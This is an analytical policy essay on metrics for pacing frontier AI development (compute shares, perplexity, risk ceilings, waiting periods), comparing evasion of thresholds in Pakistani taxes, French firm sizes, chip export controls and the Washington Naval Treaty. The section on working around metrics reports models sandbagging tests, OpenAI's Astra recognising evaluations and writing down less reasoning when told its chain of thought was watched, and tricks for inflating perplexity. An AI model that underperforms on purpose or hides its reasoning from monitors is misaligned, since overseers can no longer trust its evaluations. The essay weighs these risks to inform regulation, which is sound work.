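The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, is much more willing to propose numbers, though it calls them tentative. Its simplest option is a temporary pause, which the government could impose by making companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers. A softer version would require companies to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on customers and at least 25 per cent on safety research with published results, leaving at most 5 per cent for improving capabilities. The group assumes that the safety research would also produce capability gains worth another 5 per cent. An alternative to these minimums would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to assist AI research. The group's most ambitious option is a ceiling on risk, for example less than 1 per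 cent existential risk per company per month.

That last figure comes from a rough calculation. The group supposes that an unrestrained transition to AI that outperforms top human experts would carry a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could cut this to around 40 per cent without letting China overtake the United States. If three companies each ran an independent 1 per cent risk every month, their combined risk would reach 40 per cent in about 17 months. The group calls the ceiling enormously high.

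In November its members Larsen and Dean (2026) reworked the compute option in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In the paper's example, research on capabilities falls from 64 per cent of a company's compute to 19 per cent under the rule. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping this share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year. The treaty drafts instead cap the size of a training run. Because Larsen and Dean's cap applies to a share, a company that doubles its stock of chips also doubles the compute it may use for capabilities.

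*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expresses more doubt about whether pacing is wise at all. If pacing becomes necessary, the paper proposes first specifying thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The paper's outline of this strategy gives no numerical threshold. Setting one is difficult partly because AI research combines several skills. In an earlier article for Noahpinion, the institute found evidence of exponential progress in software engineering but less clear evidence for research taste, the judgement about which ideas to pursue.

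| Proposal | Metric | Threshold | Measurer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, capability thresholds | What the model can do | Blank | Agencies or licensed third parties | Government may block training or deployment without better safeguards |
| Amodei, waiting period | Gain in capability | "Significantly greater" | Not settled; an agency may extend the wait | 60 to 90 days without use in capability research |
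| OpenAI | Perplexity and other evaluations | Blank | Blank | No further progress without demonstrated safeguards |
| AI Futures Project, compute minimums | Shares of a company's compute | 70% for customers, 25% for safety | Auditors with extensive access | Government adjusts the shares as measured capabilities change |
| AI Futures Project, age limit | Time since training ended | 9 months | Auditors who review how companies use models | No use in AI research before that age |
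| AI Futures Project, risk ceiling | Estimated existential risk | 1% per company per month | Several third-party assessors | Company must reduce its risk |
| Institute for Progress | Automation of AI research | Blank | Not settled | Incentives to move resources to safer work |

Leaving the number blank may be honest, because any number chosen now would be partly a guess. It also makes a proposal easier to endorse, since companies that would disagree about the number can all support the principle. Legislators sometimes use a description instead of a number. According to Fist and colleagues, the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would require reports on internal models that have shown an unprompted ability to "materially accelerate or automate" advanced AI research. Such a vague threshold does limited harm when crossing it only triggers a report, but the vagueness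 would matter much more if crossing it stopped a company's work.

### Perplexity and composite indices

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To measure its perplexity, an evaluator averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens that actually came next. This average is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. With natural logarithms, the perplexity is e raised to the power of this average.

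Suppose a model gave the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, their average is 1.39, and the perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens. Models that predict better have lower perplexity, so a developer would cross a perplexity threshold by going below it.

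OpenAI measures log-perplexity on text and code that it keeps out of training. The Free Press Journal reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the logarithms are natural, these scores equal perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics when scores fell below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them.

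*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues for perplexity as the metric because most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. A limit on how well models predict might therefore restrain abilities that nobody has written a test for. It would also register gains from better algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this point in a comment reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural metric to create limits around.

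Mint's *Explained* quotes four weaknesses that Pachocki himself lists. The first is that scores are hard to compare across laboratories, because developers test on different texts and train on different mixtures of data. Even on identical text, scores differ if developers split it into tokens differently. For example, two models might predict a 100-character passage equally well, with negative log-probabilities that add up to 30 for each. A model that reads the passage as 25 tokens would have a log-perplexity of 1.2, while one that reads it as 20 tokens would have a log-perplexity of 1.5. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.3 for both, which corrects for tokenization but not for the differences in data. According to thezvi, the path of scores within one company's series of models is the most useful information at first. That would be enough for a trigger tied to a company's own past scores,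 but a threshold common to all companies needs scores that assessors can compare.

Pachocki's second caveat is that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. He also concedes that it misses gains made outside pre-training. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, makes a model much more capable but does not lower its perplexity. thezvi finds little difference on OpenAI's own chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

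His last caveat is that the lowest possible score is unknown. Some of any text is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero. If the minimum were 0.6, a fall from 0.99 to 0.94 would close about an eighth of the gap, while an equal fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would close half. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence near the minimum. Successive thresholds would then have to be set increasingly close together, but nobody knows how close.

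Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much AI progress could continue under a perplexity limit. He took 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index from their base models' perplexity and their release dates. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The frontier of such models rose by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 per cent of the progress continued without any improvement in perplexity (95 per cent interval 35 to 75). If this holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result applies exactly to them, particularly because companies subject to a limit would put more effort into improving their models in other ways, in which case the limit would slow progress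 even less than he estimates.

The philosopher Toby Ord also objected that OpenAI measured perplexity on code, which recent models train on more heavily. Ivanov found nearly the same trend on code, web text and other material. But the comparison covers only published models, and OpenAI's held-out data set is small, as thezvi notes.

The index Ivanov used, from the research organisation Epoch, places results from many benchmarks on a single scale. The AI Futures Project suggests an index of this kind for adjusting its compute minimums. Such an index would capture gains from post-training and reasoning that perplexity misses, and its benchmarks are closer to useful work. But an evaluator can apply it fully only to a finished model, whereas the developer knows the base model's perplexity before post-training begins. An index also covers only the abilities its benchmarks test, so the unexpected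 abilities that worry Pachocki could grow without raising the score.

Neither metric has a known level at which a model becomes dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Anyone who sets a perplexity threshold in advance faces the same difficulty as those who draft a compute cap. Anthropic prefers evaluations of specific capabilities, but thezvi objects that it has named no concrete metric to replace perplexity.

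### How developers could work around each metric

A company has reason to inflate a benchmark score that brings customers, for example by training on material that resembles the test. When a high score brings restrictions, the company has reason to make the model underperform instead, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project expects some companies to try this on tests of AI research. It proposes that assessors fine-tune the model on AI research tasks, since a model that already has the skill should recover it with little training. It also proposes that automated auditors search the company's research records for training that teaches a model to underperform.

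Those checks work best when a company gives the instruction, but a model may also change its behaviour without being told to when it recognises a test. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell around half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote down much less of its reasoning. This is a problem for OpenAI's plan to judge the first threshold by monitorability. A developer could pass such a test by making its model appear easier to follow, and the assessor would have to work out whether the written reasoning was related to the model's decisions.

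Developers under a perplexity limit would want a higher, and therefore worse, score, and they could raise it artificially. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter zero probability, yet it may still be highly capable at everything else. A developer could raise the score less suspiciously by making a model with a log-perplexity of 0.65 assign a probability of about two in a billion to one token in every hundred. Each such token contributes 20 to the sum, which raises the average to about 0.84. On OpenAI's scale, that would move the model from beyond the next expected window back to near past models. An auditor who could inspect the score token by token would probably notice this, but the average alone would not reveal it.

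A model's age is harder to falsify, since a company's records should show when it finished a training run. But an age limit encourages companies to train earlier and more often. Under a nine-month limit, a company that completes a new model every six months must do its research with a model between 9 and 15 months old, while a company that completes one every month can use a model between 9 and 10 months old. The regulator must also decide whether improving a model after its declared completion date restarts the nine-month wait. If it does, companies will avoid even useful corrections. If it doesn't, they can declare a model finished early and improve it while they wait.

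The AI Futures Project still sees an advantage in the age limit. If progress is slow, a nine-month-old model is almost as good as a new one, and the rule has little effect on companies. If AI research accelerates sharply, the gap becomes large and the rule slows companies the most. Someone who doubts that AI will rapidly improve itself can therefore accept the rule. The same argument applies to Amodei's shorter wait. Both rules depend on distinguishing capabilities research from safety research, because a company could exploit an exemption for safety work by labelling other work as safety research. The AI Futures Project would drop the exemption if it proved too easy to abuse.

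The compute minimums also raise this problem of labels. A company could serve an outside customer that generated training data and sent it back, or it could train on the records of ordinary customers. The AI Futures Project would therefore prohibit companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data. For safety research, it proposes that companies publish their work, so that no one has to judge what counts as safety. A company that used its safety compute for capabilities would bear the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. However, a company might keep its best code and algorithms out of the experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the safety research less relevant to its real systems. The group would start with a minimum of about 5 per cent and raise it once the arrangement worked.

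Under a risk ceiling, a company's best way to comply may be to persuade the assessor that its systems are safe. The AI Futures Project would average the estimates of several independent assessors, keeping each assessor's weight the same for every company so that no company could choose a friendly one. It admits that companies will still press assessors to find their systems safe, and that institutions have trouble resisting such pressure. In his reply to Amodei, thezvi sees a related weakness in written risk reports. He doubts that a legislator could specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game, and notes that Anthropic already has one framework for California's SB 53 and a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

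A risk ceiling would nevertheless reward conduct that the other metrics don't measure. The AI Futures Project gives the example of an algorithm that is ten times less efficient but safer. A company under a compute minimum has nothing to gain from adopting it, but a company close to its risk ceiling could use it to lower its risk and continue.

### Critics of the plans

Many critics think the companies' plans would slow AI too little. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, welcomes the waiting period but estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, if maintained throughout, would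 delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The company has also postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. His estimates come from the group's own forecasting model and have wide ranges, but they are the only attempt here to convert the waiting periods into a delay.

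Anthropic's 14 days also left Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, nearly speechless. He too uses the image of driving through fog near a cliff, and says Amodei offers to slow from 90 km/h to 85 when he needs to stop. If six more generations of Claude followed the start of recursive self-improvement, as Häggström supposes, the 14-day waits would total 84 days. Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step. The law he proposes would go further, but not as far as Häggström wants.

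The disagreement with Amodei over capability thresholds is more basic. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises rules under which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Such rules may stop a company too late, since stolen algorithms can do harm before any deployment. He also thinks that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors under commercial pressure would approve companies that continue dangerously. Amodei's version would allow the government to block training as well as deployment, which meets part of the first objection but not the second. The AI Futures Project published Westover's article on its own blog, months after calling a well-run risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal regime, though one that needs preparation.

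Other critics doubt Anthropic's motives. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic published its plan eleven days after its shares began trading, and that nobody outside the company can check when pre-training would otherwise have begun. Anthropic had told investors in October that it had delayed pre-training by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but objects that Anthropic decides when the delay ends and which work counts as exempt safety research. This objection is strong against the voluntary measures but weaker against the proposed law, which would give outside evaluators access and let an agency control the waiting period.

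Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, fears the law more than the promise. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never addresses aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also argues that rules for frontier laboratories would let the incumbents write the terms and keep others out. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, so the rules would not burden most start-ups, but they would apply to a newcomer just as it became a serious rival. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process for decisions to block a model, to prevent arbitrary or secret judgements. Lifland replies that contested judgements are unavoidable for now, and that he would still rather have the government make them than the companies.

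The choice of metric affects how easily an official could abuse the rule. The AI Futures Project considers its risk ceiling especially vulnerable to abuse by a malicious government, because nobody could prove that an assessor's estimate was biased against a disfavoured company. A compute minimum applies the same percentage to every company. An official could still take a bribe to overlook a violation, but an investigator could check the company's chip use against the rule.

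## Why actors stop just short of a threshold

A developer can stay below a trigger by training a slightly smaller model, without manipulating a test or mislabeling its research. When many actors do this, they cluster just below the threshold. Economists call this bunching and have measured it in tax records and company data that are far better than anything available for AI. Whether actors bunch depends largely on how the cost of compliance rises at the threshold.

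### A fixed cost compared with a charge per unit

Suppose every actor has a size it would choose if there were no rule, and each unit up to that size is worth 1. A rule then imposes a fixed cost of 15 on anyone larger than 100. An actor that would have chosen 108 gets 108 − 15 = 93 if it goes ahead and 100 if it stops at 100, so it stops. An actor that would have chosen 130 gets 115 if it goes ahead, so it does. The two options are equally good for an actor that would have chosen 115, so actors that would have chosen sizes between 100 and 115 stop at 100. With one actor at each unit of size, about 15 of them end up at 100, and none end up between 100 and 115.

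If a charge of 0.15 on each unit above 100 replaces the fixed cost, the actor that would have chosen 108 pays 8 × 0.15 = 1.20 and keeps 106.80, which is better than the 100 it would keep by stopping at the threshold. Every further unit still brings a net 0.85, so no actor has a reason to stop at 100 and the gap disappears. An actor of size 200 pays 15 under either rule, but the first unit above 100 adds 15 under the fixed cost, which makes the threshold a notch, and 0.15 under the per-unit charge, which makes it a kink.

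Real actors usually value their last units less than their first, which makes both effects stronger. Suppose an actor would have chosen 130, but the 30 units above 100 are worth only 0.4 each. It would gain 12 and lose 15 by crossing the notch, so it stops at 100, even though 130 is well outside the range from 100 to 115. At the kink, an actor stops only if its next unit is worth less than 0.15. A kink can therefore produce a small cluster, but no gap.

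### Pakistani taxpayers

Pakistan's income tax had notches because each bracket's rate applied to a person's entire income. If the rate rose from 5 to 7.5 per cent at 300,000 rupees, for example, crossing that line would add 7,500 rupees to the tax bill. Anyone earning between 300,000 and about 308,100 would take home less than someone earning exactly 300,000. If everyone understood the tax and could freely adjust their income, nobody would report an income in that range.

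Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, examined all personal income tax returns for 2006 to 2008, about a million a year. They estimated how many people would have been at each income without the notches by fitting a smooth curve to the actual numbers, leaving out incomes near the notches. They also allowed for rounding, because the notches were at round numbers and nearly 60 per cent of self-employed people reported their income in whole thousands. Among those who didn't round, the excess below the notches was 16 to 44 times the height of the curve.

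Even so, between 50 and 80 per cent of the self-employed in these ranges, and about 90 per cent of wage earners, stayed there when they could have gained by reporting less. Kleven and Waseem infer that without inattention and other obstacles, bunching would be two to five times larger among the self-employed and ten times larger among wage earners. People who had filed returns before were less likely to make this mistake, so bunching may grow as actors learn a rule.

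The best evidence that the notches caused the bunching comes from a 2008 reform that let wage earners choose a second tax schedule, which in effect replaced each notch with kinks at other incomes. Bunching disappeared at the old notches, and the new kinks produced no statistically significant bunching.

The study measures changes in reported income, which may differ from changes in work. By comparing wage earners' returns with their employers' reports, Kleven and Waseem estimate that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was real. They had no such reports for the self-employed. They also found that income responds only weakly to ordinary changes in tax rates. A notch can therefore cause heavy bunching even among actors who are not very sensitive to cost, because the first step over the line is so expensive.

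Kinks can also be harmful, however. Waseem, in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, reports strong bunching at a kink in Pakistan's company tax. Companies paid 35 per cent of their profits or 0.5 per cent of their turnover, whichever was more, so the basis of the tax changed at a reported profit of 0.5/35, or 1.43 per cent of turnover. Companies clustered there in the years when the rule applied, but not in 2008, when there was no turnover tax. The change in real incentives at that point was tiny, so changes in production alone could explain the cluster only if output were implausibly sensitive to tax. More likely, companies had been overstating their costs to reduce taxable profit, which no longer lowered their tax once it was based on turnover.

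Actors may also mistake a kink for a notch. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* finds that South African taxpayers appear to treat the income at which they first owe tax as if it were a notch. A threshold that first brings a developer under regulation might similarly deter it more than the formal cost alone would.

### French firms with 49 employees

French law imposes many extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees, such as funding a works council with at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, setting up a health and safety committee and reporting their employment contracts every month. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records from 1995 to 2007 to estimate the cost of these duties, concentrating on about 200,000 manufacturing firms. Many more firms had 49 employees than had 50. Twelve per cent of firms with 49 employees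 stayed at exactly that size for two years running, compared with 4 per cent of firms with 47.

To estimate the cost from this pattern, Garicano and colleagues assumed that without the duties the number of firms would fall steadily with size according to a power law, as is common in other countries. The actual distribution has a bulge just below 50 workers, a shortage from 50 to about 58, and then the usual decline at a lower level. From that lower level, they inferred a continuing cost equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They estimate that the total cost jumps to about a fifth of an average annual wage at the 50th worker, then rises by 2.3 per cent of a wage with each additional worker. The rule therefore creates a small notch followed by a kink, and it affects even large firms far above the threshold.

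The 2.3 per cent estimate depends on how quickly the model assumes returns diminish as a firm grows. Varying that assumption gives estimates from 0.7 to 5.9 per cent. The evidence that firms hold back is stronger than the evidence on what the duties cost them. Firms with just under 50 employees are unusually productive for their size, which suggests that some would otherwise have grown.

Garicano and colleagues also looked for other ways that firms avoid the duties. Independent firms bunch below the threshold too, so splitting into subsidiaries cannot explain the whole pattern. But the break at 50 is smaller when each group's subsidiaries are counted together, which could mean that some groups did split themselves. Investment per worker rises sharply around the threshold, a sign that firms replace workers with equipment. The researchers think false reporting is unlikely to explain much, since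 workers are hard to hide and France employed 2,190 inspectors in 2009.

The study cannot show whether the duties are worthwhile. Garicano and colleagues estimate the loss at 1.3 per cent of GDP if wages adjust freely and about 3.4 per cent if they adjust only partly. Most of the lower figure is the cost of compliance, which they treat as waste, though they acknowledge that they do not count benefits such as fewer workplace accidents. The size distribution of firms also cannot show which duties firms most want to avoid.

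### Chips designed to fall below export thresholds

American controls on chip exports to China offer the clearest example in AI, because suppliers publish the specifications of their chips. The Commerce Department's rule of October 2022 required a licence only for chips that exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and whose speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers they processed, was at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a data exchange rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second and a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992.

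Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the A100's processing speed but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It then made a similar change to the faster H100 and sold the result as the H800. Because a chip needed a licence only if it met both the processing and data-exchange thresholds, the H800 could be exported without one even though its processing power was more than three times the threshold. The rule failed to limit processing power, but it did make large training runs less efficient, since these spread work over thousands of chips that must exchange results. The Chinese company DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

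In October 2023, the department removed the condition on data exchange, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also set lower score thresholds for chips with high performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area. Without these lower thresholds, a supplier could have replaced one large chip with several small ones that each scored below 4,800. A lower tier of control began at a score of 2,400 for chips above a modest density.

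Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 (148 × 16), just below the threshold of 2,400 but only about 15 per cent of the H100's score. The rule therefore greatly reduced the processing power of each chip. It had much less effect on inference, where speed often depends on how fast a chip can read its memory. The thresholds did not count memory, and the H20 could read its memory faster than the H100 could. The government closed this gap in April 2025 by requiring a licence for the H20, but said in July that it would grant licences.

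In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. A January 2026 rule set case-by-case review for chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 was well below both limits, with a score of about 15,800 and bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. More capability could now reach China, but because the government had decided to allow it, this is little evidence of avoidance.

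The thresholds applied to the export of a chip, so a Chinese company could still rent controlled chips in a data centre in another country. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to such rentals. Renting abroad weakens a limit on computing power, but the chips stay outside China, where the supplier can cut off access, so the original controls still had some value even when they did not prevent a particular training run.

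### How AI developers can respond

Developers have four broad ways to stay below a compute threshold. They can shrink a training run, divide the work into activities that the law counts separately, use inputs that the law does not count, or move the activity outside the law's reach. The French and chip cases include versions of all four. Only shrinking the run necessarily reduces the computation used to train a model, and even that may not make the model less capable if the developer also finds a better algorithm.

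Much of the legal literature concerns division and substitution. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine four techniques that reduce training compute or add capability with little of it. They compare the EU AI Act with the 2023 US executive order, which was still in force when they wrote.

| Technique | Gap in the law | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
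| Fine-tuning | The American order did not say whether it counted | Count it when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Reuse of an existing model to train another | Neither law was clear if the first model was below the threshold | Allow for a saving of up to about tenfold |
| Expansion of a trained model into a larger one | Neither law covered cases where both models were below the threshold | Allow for a saving of 20–76% |
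| Extra inference | Neither law counted it | Take it into account when calculating whether a model meets the threshold |

The 15 per cent rule for fine-tuning is based on evidence that performance improves by a statistically significant amount, about 2 per cent, once fine-tuning reaches 14.4 per cent of the original compute. But this remedy creates another notch, since a developer could stop at 14 per cent. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a similar problem, because it would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

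The allowance for model expansion is harder to apply because the estimated compute saving is uncertain. Suppose a developer used 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total to train and expand a model. If expansion saved 20 per cent, training the model from scratch would have taken 5 × 10^24, half the EU threshold. If it saved 76 per cent, training from scratch would have taken about 1.7 × 10^25, well above the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings. A regulator could use the estimates as a reason to examine a model more closely, but they are too imprecise to determine a developer's legal duties.

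Inference is the largest of these gaps. Pistillo and Villalobos report that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference can typically replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model well below 10^25 FLOP could therefore perform like one well above it, at least on some tasks and at a high cost per answer. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that the EU threshold may matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives officials a definite way to decide which models to look at. If so, leaving inference out of the count is a more serious problem.

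A developer may use an input that a threshold does not count without intending to avoid the law. Caputo attributes the shift toward reasoning models to disappointing returns from larger pre-training runs and a limited supply of training data. A company might make this change even without a threshold. The developer's intent matters little to a regulator worried about dangerous models, but a great deal to one deciding whether to punish the developer or change the metric.

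A company can combine relocation with reuse. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a company that trains a large model outside the EU, never offers it there, and uses it to train a smaller model, below 10^25 FLOP, for the European market. The law firm doubts that this would work reliably, because Article 51 also allows classification based on benchmarks and other technical evidence. Officials could classify the smaller model on those grounds without establishing everything that happened elsewhere, but they would need to notice the model and have a test good enough to justify the decision.

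### Whether AI developers already bunch

A literature search found no study that measures bunching just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning count the models above each threshold, but those counts cannot show whether an unusual number stopped just below. Epoch AI names Yi Lightning and Llama-3 70B as models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. Some models would fall just below any line, even one with no legal effect, so these two examples do not establish bunching.

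A proper test would need an estimate of how many models would have been just below the threshold if it didn't exist. Kleven and Waseem could use about a million tax returns a year, but Kumar and Manning forecast only about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. The legal duties are also recent, and the typical size of a training run has been changing quickly for other reasons.

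Training compute is also poorly measured. *Data-Centric AI Governance (2024)* notes that most well-known commercial developers do not disclose their training compute, so researchers rely on outside estimates. In Garicano and colleagues' model of firm sizes, the bulge below 50 employees is visible when the typical measurement error is around 15 per cent, but almost invisible when it is around 65 per cent. Even the two standard methods of calculating training compute differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. Errors of that size could hide a real cluster or, if analysts round their estimates to 10^25, create a false one.

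The way researchers find models could also make bunching below a threshold harder to detect. To count models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI searched for those with benchmark scores at least as high as the weakest models known to exceed that threshold. This method may miss weaker models just below it. For thresholds well below the frontier, Epoch AI says the true number of models could easily be four times its projections.

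If bunching occurs, developers planning runs slightly above a threshold are the most likely to do it. At the price implied by the treaty draft's estimate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $10 million. Suppose compliance cost $1 million and each unit of compute was worth twice its price. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP would give up a net gain of $0.5 million by stopping at the threshold, but would save $1 million in compliance costs, so it would stop. One planning 5 × 10^25 would give up $40 million to save the same $1 million, so it would go ahead. If compute was worth more than twice its price, even fewer developers would stop. The leading companies' runs are far above 10^25, so they would have little reason to cut them to avoid the EU's duties.

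### When a cluster is a sign of success

Bunching below a threshold shows that actors respond to it, but whether the rule has failed depends on its purpose. The French rules are meant to provide worker representation and safety committees, and they require neither from a firm that stays at 49 employees. If a treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP, a cluster of training runs at 9 × 10^23 FLOP would be evidence of compliance. Military and naval agreements that limit size also give their parties a reason to build up to the limit.

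The EU threshold is a harder case because it is meant to identify models that need closer attention, not to keep models small. A provider that reduces a planned run from 1.05 × 10^25 to 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP gives up about 6 per cent of the compute, probably with little loss of capability, and avoids the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. A provider that planned 5 × 10^25 FLOP and stopped at the same point would give up four-fifths of the compute. Both models would appear in the same place in the data, although the second provider would have given up much more capability.

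The width of the gap above a threshold helps to distinguish these cases. In the earlier example, no models fell between 100 and 115, so each actor gave up at most 15 units, or 7.5 on average if their original plans were evenly spread across that range. A wide gap above a compute threshold would suggest that developers were staying well below what they had planned, while a narrow one would suggest small adjustments to escape the duties. Graduated obligations would weaken the incentive for such adjustments, but they would also weaken a threshold intended to hold developers back.

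Even a wide gap would show only that developers used less of what the threshold measures. The H20's low score reflected a real reduction in processing power, but its fast memory still made it useful for inference. To judge whether a compute threshold had reduced risk, a regulator would have to compare the capabilities of models just below it with those of models just above it.

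## Evasion of size limits in naval and military agreements

A tax office can audit people who bunch below its thresholds, but states that sign a treaty have no higher authority over them. Two agreements show how governments behave without one. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the size of warships. The Vienna Document 2011 commits the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include Russia and the United States, to announce large military exercises and invite observers to the largest.

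Governments responded to these limits by building lawfully up to them, moving into categories the rules did not restrict, dividing one activity into several, or declaring false figures. Only a false declaration is clearly evasion. Dividing an activity can be lawful avoidance or evasion, depending on whether the parts really are separate.

### Cruisers under the Washington Naval Treaty

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the treaty, whose text appears in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). New capital ships, mainly battleships and battlecruisers, could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches. Replacement capital ships could total 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Aircraft carriers also had individual and total limits. Other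 warships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches, but the treaty did not limit their number. These included cruisers, the fast, medium-sized ships that scouted for a fleet and protected or raided trade.

The treaty limited the total tonnage of battleships but not of cruisers. A navy allowed 525,000 tons of battleships could have 15 of 35,000 tons or 21 of 25,000, so larger ships meant fewer ships. For cruisers, only money forced that choice, and a navy that built 7,000-ton cruisers risked meeting a rival's 10,000-ton ones. The 10,000-ton limit was also much larger than most cruisers of the time. Britain had proposed this limit so that it could keep its own large cruisers, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*. By the end of 1926 all five navies had laid down cruisers with 8-inch guns and a designed size at or near 10,000 tons. The treaty permitted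 these ships, and its maximum had become the normal size for a new heavy cruiser.

The limit was an unusually steep notch. A ship of 10,001 tons, or one with a single 9-inch gun, counted as a capital ship. It would have counted against the navy's capital-ship total, and the treaty suspended capital-ship construction until November 1931, apart from a few listed exceptions. A navy therefore had no lawful use for a 12,000-ton cruiser. With battleship building almost stopped, navies competed instead in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit.

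Navies could also avoid the limits by building small aircraft carriers. The treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons designed exclusively to carry aircraft, so carriers at or below that size did not count toward a navy's carrier total. Japan laid down the Ryūjō in 1929 as a carrier of about 8,000 tons to use this gap. The London Naval Treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the limits to small carriers and barred them from carrying guns above 6.1 inches.

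Evading a limit by splitting something large into smaller parts had no close equivalent at sea. Three 10,000-ton cruisers cannot replace one battleship, and splitting a fleet into more ships does not reduce the tonnage counted toward a total limit.

### Standard displacement and overweight ships

All these tonnages are standard displacement, which the treaty defined as the weight of the finished ship with its crew, engines, weapons, ammunition, food, fresh water and the stores it was intended to carry in war, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. A ton is 2,240 pounds. Because fuel did not count, navies that needed long range, such as the American and British ones, did not have to give up guns or armour to get it. The definition also left some judgement to the builder, who knew best what a ship was "intended" to carry in war.

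Several ships exceeded their declared tonnage:

| Ships | Declared | Approximate actual standard displacement | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's Zara-class cruisers | 10,000 tons | 11,500 tons or more | At least 15% |
| Japan's Myōkō-class cruisers | 10,000 tons | 11,000 tons | 10% |
| The American carriers Lexington and Saratoga | 33,000 tons | 36,000 tons | 9% |

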